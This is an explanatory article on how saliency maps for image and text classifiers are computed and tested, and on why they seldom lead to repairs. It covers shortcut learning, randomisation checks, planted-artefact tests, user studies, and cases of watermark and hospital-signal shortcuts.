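# Why saliency maps are hard to act on, and training methods that supervise what models look at

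## What a saliency map shows and what it would take to act on it

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input matters to a machine-learning model's output. On a photograph, the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay that is brightest over the most influential pixels; in a text, they attach to single words. The score of one pixel, region or word is its attribution. Engineers and researchers use saliency maps to check whether a model depends on sensible evidence, for example whether a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays relies on the lungs or on a hospital's mark in the corner of the scan. A map can suggest that the model relies on the wrong evidence, but it does not show how to fix the model, and a map that looks better after a change does not prove that the model has improved. Explanation-guided learning is a family of training methods meant to correct what the model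 relies on. People mark the relevant or irrelevant parts of the training inputs, and training then pushes the model to rely on the relevant ones.

### Image classifiers, loss and training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" and "sheep". A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) briefly describes the usual training procedure. Its convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. For every labelled training image, a loss function compares the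 predicted probabilities with the true class. The loss is usually cross-entropy, also called log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. It is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 3.0 when it is 5%. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training set.

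This loss depends only on the labels and the predicted probabilities, not on the reasons for a prediction. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them has as low a loss as one that recognises the animal, as long as the training cows stand on grass.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, on images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once position no longer correlated with shape, because it had learned to use the objects' positions. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data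 but fails on data from a different one. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature that such a rule uses, such as position for the stars or grass for the cows.

A difference between the training data and the test data is a distribution shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has a formal version of the case that matters here. Split the input $x$ into two parts, $x^c$ and $x^s$, and let $y$ be the label. A model is open to the problem when

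$$p_{train}(x^c \mid y) = p_{test}(x^c \mid y) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{train}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{test}(x^s \mid y).$$

The core features $x^c$ have the same relationship to the label everywhere, as the appearance of an infected lung should. The relationship varies for spurious features $x^s$, such as a hospital's mark on a scan. A test set split at random from the training data has the same marks in the same proportions, so you can't tell from a high score whether the model relies on them. Saliency maps are of interest because they might reveal this.

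### Four ways to compute a map

The oldest of the four methods here is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, whose score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$. There the size of each weight tells how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

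$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|_{x = x_0}$$

$M_i$ is how fast the score for class $c$ changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. It describes the score's behavior only near the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

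Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for images often a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The result gives each pixel a share of the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, and the shares add up to exactly that difference. In the one-variable example, the input now gets the full attribution of 1. However, the method requires choosing a baseline, and a different baseline can give a different map.

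Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. With $y^c$ for the class score and $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big).$$

$\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the class score. The method sums the feature maps, weighted by these values, and then applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The resulting heat map shows only the places that raise the class score, so it omits evidence against the class. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper, so a small mark on a scan can share a cell with surrounding tissue.

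Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ covered, the score of that part is

$$O_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i}),$$

the drop in the output when the part is gone. With the face of a Pomeranian covered, their classifier's top answer changed to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. The weakness, as Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out, is that an image with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data. The output may drop because the input is odd and not because an important part is missing.

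These methods measure different things. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how much a change in the input would change the output, from saliency, how much the actual input contributed to the output. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, while integrated gradients and occlusion measure saliency. The choice of output to explain also matters. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) find no consensus on what the maps are for, and note that "why husky?" and "why husky and not Shih Tzu?" are different questions. Someone who wants to repair a model should know which question a map addresses.

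### Attention weights, plausibility and faithfulness

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, and some older text models contain attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one and set how much each position in the text draws on the others. The model computes them for every prediction, and they look like a saliency map. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared them with gradient scores in recurrent networks, an older kind of text model. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset, where 1 would be full agreement, and they could often find a very different set of attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and showed that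 these alternative weights did badly on a diagnostic test that they devised. Bastings and Filippova argue more simply that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each position may already hold information from its neighbours, while saliency methods typically follow the whole path from input to output. Their argument should apply more strongly to transformers, which stack many attention layers. Jain and Wallace's correlations come from recurrent networks and may not hold for transformers.

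A second, more damaging confusion is between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difference with an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more convincing explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because they would have to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. The overlap between a saliency map and a region a doctor has outlined therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be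 perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### A model with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what is in a map and what is not. Suppose a scan has two features, each +1 or −1: $x_s$ records whether a hospital's metal token is visible, and $x_c$ whether the lung shows a sign of pneumonia. The label $y$ is +1 for sick and −1 for healthy, equally often. In the training data the token agrees with the label in 90% of scans and the lung sign in 80%, independently of each other once the label is fixed. A logistic model computes

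$$f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c, \qquad p(\text{sick}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}},$$

and its log-loss on one scan is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. With plenty of data, training arrives at $w_s = \ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $w_c = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The token outweighs the lung sign whenever they disagree, so the model always follows the token. It is right on 90% of scans like the training scans. At a hospital where the token agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, it is right on 10%. A model with the lung sign alone would score 80% at both.

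The input gradient of $f$ is (2.20, 1.39) for every scan. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion that sets a feature to zero both multiply these numbers by the feature values. If the map shows the gradient of the probability instead, it is (0.058, 0.036) for a scan with both token and lung sign, to which the model assigns a probability of 97%, and (0.47, 0.30) for a scan with the token alone. The proportions stay the same, but the map is eight times fainter for the first scan, where the model is more confident.

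The map correctly shows that the token counts 1.6 times as much as the lung sign. A person has to supply the knowledge that the token is the shortcut, because the numbers would be the same if the names of the two features were swapped. The gradient also doesn't show what the accuracy will be at the next hospital, and the map doesn't show how to fix the problem. One could delete the token from the scans, or collect new scans in which it is equally common among the sick and the healthy, which would bring its weight to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Either fix would lower accuracy on the old kind of data from 90% to 80%.

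The gradient map can even look better without any change in the model's predictions. If we record the token as +10 or −10 instead of +1 or −1, training gives it a weight of 0.22 and the predictions stay the same. But the gradient is now (0.22, 1.39), which is larger for the lung than for the token. Integrated gradients and occlusion avoid this particular problem because they account for the size of the input.

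A more reliable lung sign would not necessarily stop the model from relying on the token. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which one feature determined the label perfectly. A shortcut feature ten times as large agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 further features were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Gradient descent on the log-loss tends towards the solution with the smallest weights that still separates the classes, and the model could use smaller weights by relying on the large shortcut and fitting the exceptions with noise. In that setting, a loss that favours equal margins, meaning equally confident answers on all examples, leads to a model that uses only the perfect feature. Changing the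 loss in this way would not fix the two-feature model above, because there the token carries information that the lung sign lacks. Two models can therefore rely on a shortcut to the same degree and have similar saliency maps, but need different fixes.

### Five steps from a map to a repair

For a saliency map to end in a better model, five things have to go right:

1. The map must reflect what the model's output depends on.
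2. A person must recognise the fault in the map.
3. The fault must be one that a location can express.
4. Some change to the data or the training must remove the fault.
5. The changed model must do better on new data.

These steps are the best way to judge the evidence on saliency maps and explanation-guided learning. A study that only produces a convincing saliency map has not reached the last two.

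Faithfulness is hard to establish in practice, quite apart from the definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Tests of saliency methods do exist, but many users seem not to know what to do about the problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of such methods, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. (About three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people who like explanations may have been more inclined to answer.)

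Recognising a fault requires knowing the task and, usually, looking at many maps. Software can sort the maps into groups, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that this grouping reveals a shortcut only after manual inspection and is not actionable by itself.

A saliency map can distinguish a cow from the grass around it, because they occupy different pixels, but it can't distinguish an object's texture from its shape, because they occupy the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A map that highlighted the animal would look right whether the network used texture or shape. In their example with stars and moons, a map that highlighted a star would also look right, even if the network used only the star's position. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe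 a medical case in which a map correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

To act on a saliency map, somebody has to change something, but Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that most methods name no "object of control": what one may modify, who may modify it and within what limits. A doctor, for example, normally cannot retrain a model as a developer can. In their survey, 38.2% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the same complaint earlier, that explanation tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal", and proposed penalizing input gradients in regions marked irrelevant. Labarta, Dreyer and Samek (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, instead intervened inside the network, giving eight experts a tool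 for turning internal components of a vision model up or down. All eight moved from inspecting the model to testing hypotheses on it, but participants warned of side effects and of corrections that work on one image and not in general.

The last step determines whether the model was repaired at all. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which the action is the choice of a changed model and the payoff is that model's accuracy on test data. The explanation is a signal that may help with the choice, but a prettier map does not itself increase the payoff. The test data must also differ from the training data in the right way, because the repaired two-feature model would look worse than the original on scans from the old hospital.

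*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) offers a general standard of this kind for research that explains models. Such work is actionable if its insights "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action here is a decision that people would not have taken without the insight. Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a vague hint that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps with something other than understanding, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. "The model uses the token" is low on both. "Collect scans in which the token is equally common among the sick and the healthy" is concrete but unvalidated until someone retrains the model and measures its accuracy at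 another hospital. Orgad and colleagues do not demand that all research meet this standard at once, but they want work that claims to improve a model to include a comparison with ordinary methods such as fine-tuning. A repair that started from a saliency map should therefore also beat what the same team could have done without the map.

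## Tests of whether saliency maps reveal a model's faults

Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary trained network's output depends on, so there is no known answer to check a saliency map against. Researchers therefore build networks for which they know what the map should do. They either destroy what a network has learned, which should change the map, or plant a shortcut in the training data, which the map should show. These experiments help test whether the map reflects the model and whether a person recognises the model's fault from the map, both of which a repair requires.

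### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The weight test replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the network's saliency maps before and after. If the maps look alike, the saliency method cannot help debug the trained network. The label test shuffles the training labels, trains a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

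Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a standard photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. This method is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives clean, attractive outlines. When it was applied to a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, the maps were virtually the same with trained and with fully random weights. In the first version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues described the method as completely invariant to the weights. They later corrected this, because randomising the lower layers does distort the map, although randomising the higher layers, nearer the output, does not.

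When several blocks of the network were randomised, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. Its rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included, but stayed high when only magnitudes were compared. This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, which contains the picture but no information about the model. For a white digit on black, the background gets an attribution of zero whatever the network computes. Someone who looks only at brightness could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

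An edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring filter positions are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so all pixels get the same value. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge stand out even if the filter is random.

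### Objections to the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the check's outcome depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it may be right for both the trained network and a random one. They therefore designed tasks on which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. Both it and the plain gradient passed the check on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map which doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging, but they doubt that the check can separate good methods from bad ones.

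Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the checks conflict with another kind of test. They replaced regions of an image with a blurred copy and measured whether the regions with high attributions affected the output most. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the input gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Part of the explanation is the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common score for how alike two images are. For two patches $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

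$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. Random noise has no covariance with anything, which makes the factor small, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent mark for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and this helps them to pass.

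Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the model in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map must not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that copy values past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in one such network and found that the class scores before and after were still correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

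The check is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer and takes the low correlation between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model sees. Given the objections, passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

### Networks that must use a planted feature

A planted feature gives a stricter test, but only if the network uses it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. A network trained on it did well with the foreground alone and with the background alone, so it was unclear which of them a correct map should highlight. To remove this ambiguity, they took photographs of two bird species and assigned the labels at random, so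 that the birds did not predict the label. They then altered the images that had been given one of the labels, adding a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue, always within a known region. A network can only beat chance by using the alteration. If it reaches 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should lie in that region.

Of 100 networks, 70% reached this accuracy. None of the five saliency methods tested consistently came close to full attribution. The best, SHAP, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. It put 69% of the attribution in the right region when that region covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, though a network can use either as evidence. LIME, for example, hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to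 the changes in output, so it can't easily test the effect of adding a missing watermark. SHAP's attribution to the watermark also rose with the size of the lettering, which is unhelpful for debugging because people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is more direct evidence against reading attention as explanation than Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients, because here we know which words the network used. Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those alone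 did far better, with nearly perfect selections in most runs. But when only half of the articles in each review carried information, these models also selected some of the useless ones.

A saliency map can highlight the location of a planted mark even on images that lack the mark. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small experiment in which every training image of a car had a white square in the top-left corner. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on the square 96% of the time for a basic saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point still fell on the empty corner 56% of the time for the basic map and 92% for Grad-CAM, presumably because the network treated an empty corner as evidence against "car".

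Saliency maps do not always reveal a model's faults. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM did not reveal the cause of the mistake. The cause was found by identifying the training image that most influenced the prediction and mapping which of its pixels mattered. Someone who studies only the saliency maps of misclassified images may therefore miss why the model got them wrong.

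Methods that score human-named concepts rather than pixels can have the same problem. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests such methods by planting a shortcut at four different rates. As the rate rises, the classifier relies less on real concepts and its accuracy on clean images falls, so the concept scores should fall too. But for one version of a method called PCBM, tested on photographs of celebrities, the scores correlated negatively with clean accuracy (−0.84), because they rose sharply when accuracy collapsed.

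### Agreement with radiologists and between methods

Another way to judge saliency maps is to compare them with what experts mark. In the largest such comparison discussed here, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three others marked the same scans to provide a human benchmark. Seven saliency methods produced maps for networks trained to detect these findings. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM's intersection over union with the reference outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was on average 24% lower than theirs, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often.

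The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, and reached 76% for lung lesions. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings. Maps could be poor even when the network classified well. It scored 0.969 at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the average overlap for them was only 0.163. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution may partly explain this, since the scans are usually about 2,000 pixels wide.

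Such overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. When the overlap is poor, the model may be using the wrong evidence and the map may show this correctly. It is also possible that the model is sound and the map is wrong, in which case a hospital might reject a good model.

Judging maps by their overlap with objects can also favour different methods than testing them on planted artefacts. *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, by Somani and Prasad, compared maps from nine methods with the outlines of objects in photographs. On pictures of birds, a version of SHAP had the lowest overlap, 0.31, against 0.70 for Grad-CAM. But SHAP was the best method in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the right answer was a planted artefact. The comparison is rough because the networks and versions of the methods differ, but it is a reason not to choose a debugging tool by how neatly it outlines objects.

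The methods also disagree with each other. Somani and Prasad found that the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4 for the same classifier and the same everyday photographs. They suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability, but not as proof that a map is right. That seems sensible, since several methods could share a bias toward sharp edges.

### Faults that the user does not know about

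In the tests so far, the experimenter knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They used X-rays of hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

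They then checked that the models really used the signal. If $c$ is the signal and $j$ the class that goes with it, the spurious score of a model $f$ is

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big[\, f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \,\big],$$

the probability that adding the signal to an image moves the prediction to class $j$ when the model had previously chosen another class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. "Faulty" and "sound" are used for these below.

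The next step was to compare maps by SSIM, where by their rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Maps compared | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
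| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Sound model on images with the signal, and the same ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound model on clean images | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four methods could locate the tag when it was in the image, but none could locate the blur, although the models relied on both. The maps of sound models also highlighted the tag nearly as much as those of faulty models, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

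The comparison on clean images represents the situation of an engineer who has never seen the tag. Guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the faulty and sound models, so the engineer would have had little chance of noticing the fault. The other methods' similarity scores, 0.35 to 0.39, are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reveal an unknown signal either, although by their own rule these scores count as weak similarity. The maps therefore differed, but an engineer with only the faulty model would have no sound model to compare it with. Two sound models trained from different random starts might also differ as much.

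The same study also tested other kinds of explanation, including TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and was less prone to false alarms, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, the scores gave no sign that the model relied on a tag.

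Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result. They first show that the similarity scores can mislead, since heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a planted stripe, against 1.000 for ideal ones. The SSIM formula may explain why noise looked similar here but different in the 2018 checks. If the maps' variances are tiny compared with $C_2$, the factor containing $C_2$ is close to 1 for any two maps, so the score depends heavily on how the maps are scaled.

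Their alternative puts a classifier in the user's place. For each artefact they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all from different random starts. With maps from 70 networks of each kind, they trained the classifier to tell whether a map came from a faulty network, and then tested it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier could only guess. With a perfect classifier, the average log-loss in bits would be

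$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if faulty and sound networks produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the two never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

For integrated gradients, the scores were between 0.72 and 0.83 on a dataset of simple flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on a dataset of coloured solids. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the solids, the classifier always recognised networks that relied on the square, even from maps of images that had no square and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such maps that would reveal the fault to a person.

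The two papers are compatible, because the maps can contain information about a fault that people cannot see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that somebody had already sorted into faulty and sound, and Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same artefact. An engineer who could assemble such a collection would already know the shortcut. The result shows that better tools for reading maps are possible, at least on simple synthetic images, but it does not show that engineers have them.

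### What people do with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group had been told about possible spurious signals and the other had not. The median ratings were:

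| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the signals rejected the faulty model. Saliency maps helped somewhat, as participants who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. But these participants still gave the faulty model a 3, a neutral rating that would hardly stop a hospital or company from using it. Knowing about the signals did not lower their rating any further.

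Earlier user studies, as Adebayo and colleagues summarise them, were not much more encouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people struggled to notice a house-price model's mistakes even though the model was linear and they could see its coefficients. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Nguyen and colleagues found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

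Two recent studies gave people easier tasks than finding a model's faults. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and had to identify which object each map referred to. A model that recognises cows partly by their surroundings could still have a map that clearly refers to the cow and that people find satisfying.

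### Confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one

There is much better evidence that saliency maps can confirm a suspected shortcut than that they can reveal an unknown one. To confirm that a model uses a hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the tag, for the class associated with the tag. Because of the false alarms, it also helps to know how the method behaves on models whose reliance is known. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which you train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether the planned method highlights it.

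But someone who already suspects the tag hardly needs a map. They can paste the tag into other scans and count how many predictions change, which is what the spurious score measures. This tests the model's behaviour directly, works equally well for blur, and still works on a model deliberately trained to produce maps that hide its faults. Maps did worst when nobody yet suspected a fault, which is when they would be most useful.

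Whether an engineer discovers a fault also depends on which scans they happen to inspect. If a mark appears on 2% of scans and the engineer inspects the maps for 50 scans chosen at random, the chance that at least one has the mark is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. If the mark appears on 0.5% of scans, the chance is 22%. Even when the sample includes a marked scan, the map must highlight the mark and the engineer must realise that it matters.

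Some newer methods therefore look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions, and uses statistical tests to compare the average rankings of three models. The method needs suitable models for comparison. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* deals with shortcuts whose location varies between images, but it starts from known sensitive attributes.

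*SpurLens* (2025) looks for misleading cues in models that process both images and text, but doesn't use saliency maps. It uses an object detector to rank images by whether a possible cue is present, then compares the model's performance at the two ends of the ranking. For 20 object-cue pairs, these performance gaps correlated at 0.988 with gaps based on human labels. The method can check many possible cues without a person looking at each image, but the detector must recognise the cue, which is easier for a physical object than for a blurred background.

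## Recorded cases of maps leading, or not leading, to repairs

When a saliency map of an ordinary model looks wrong, someone has to find out why and decide what to change. Four published cases show how far researchers got with this: a horse classifier that used a watermark, two studies of chest X-rays, and a plant-disease model that used the background.

### A horse classifier and a watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) One classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that passes statistics about small image patches to a linear classifier.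 The other was a deep network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Their average precision for recognising horses was almost equal, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model layer by layer so that the pixels' attributions add up to the score. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and they came from the same horse-themed website.

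Lapuschkin and colleagues used the map to decide what to edit in the pictures, and the edits confirmed the cause. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse after they removed the watermark, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the watermark onto the car's picture. Removing the watermark hardly changed the deep network's output.

The researchers did not repair the horse classifier. Erasing the watermarks and retraining might not have been enough, because many of the other horse pictures showed jumping competitions and the model also used the hurdles as evidence of a horse.

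In the hurdle pictures, the maps also added information that a simple test could not. Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But the deep network's maps highlighted the horses themselves, photographed from the front in mid-jump. The hurdle and the pose occurred together, so comparing accuracy with and without hurdles could not show which of the two a classifier relied on.

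### Hospital signals in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, started from a drop in performance rather than a saliency map. They trained networks on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept scans from Indiana University's network as an outside test. They measured AUC, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

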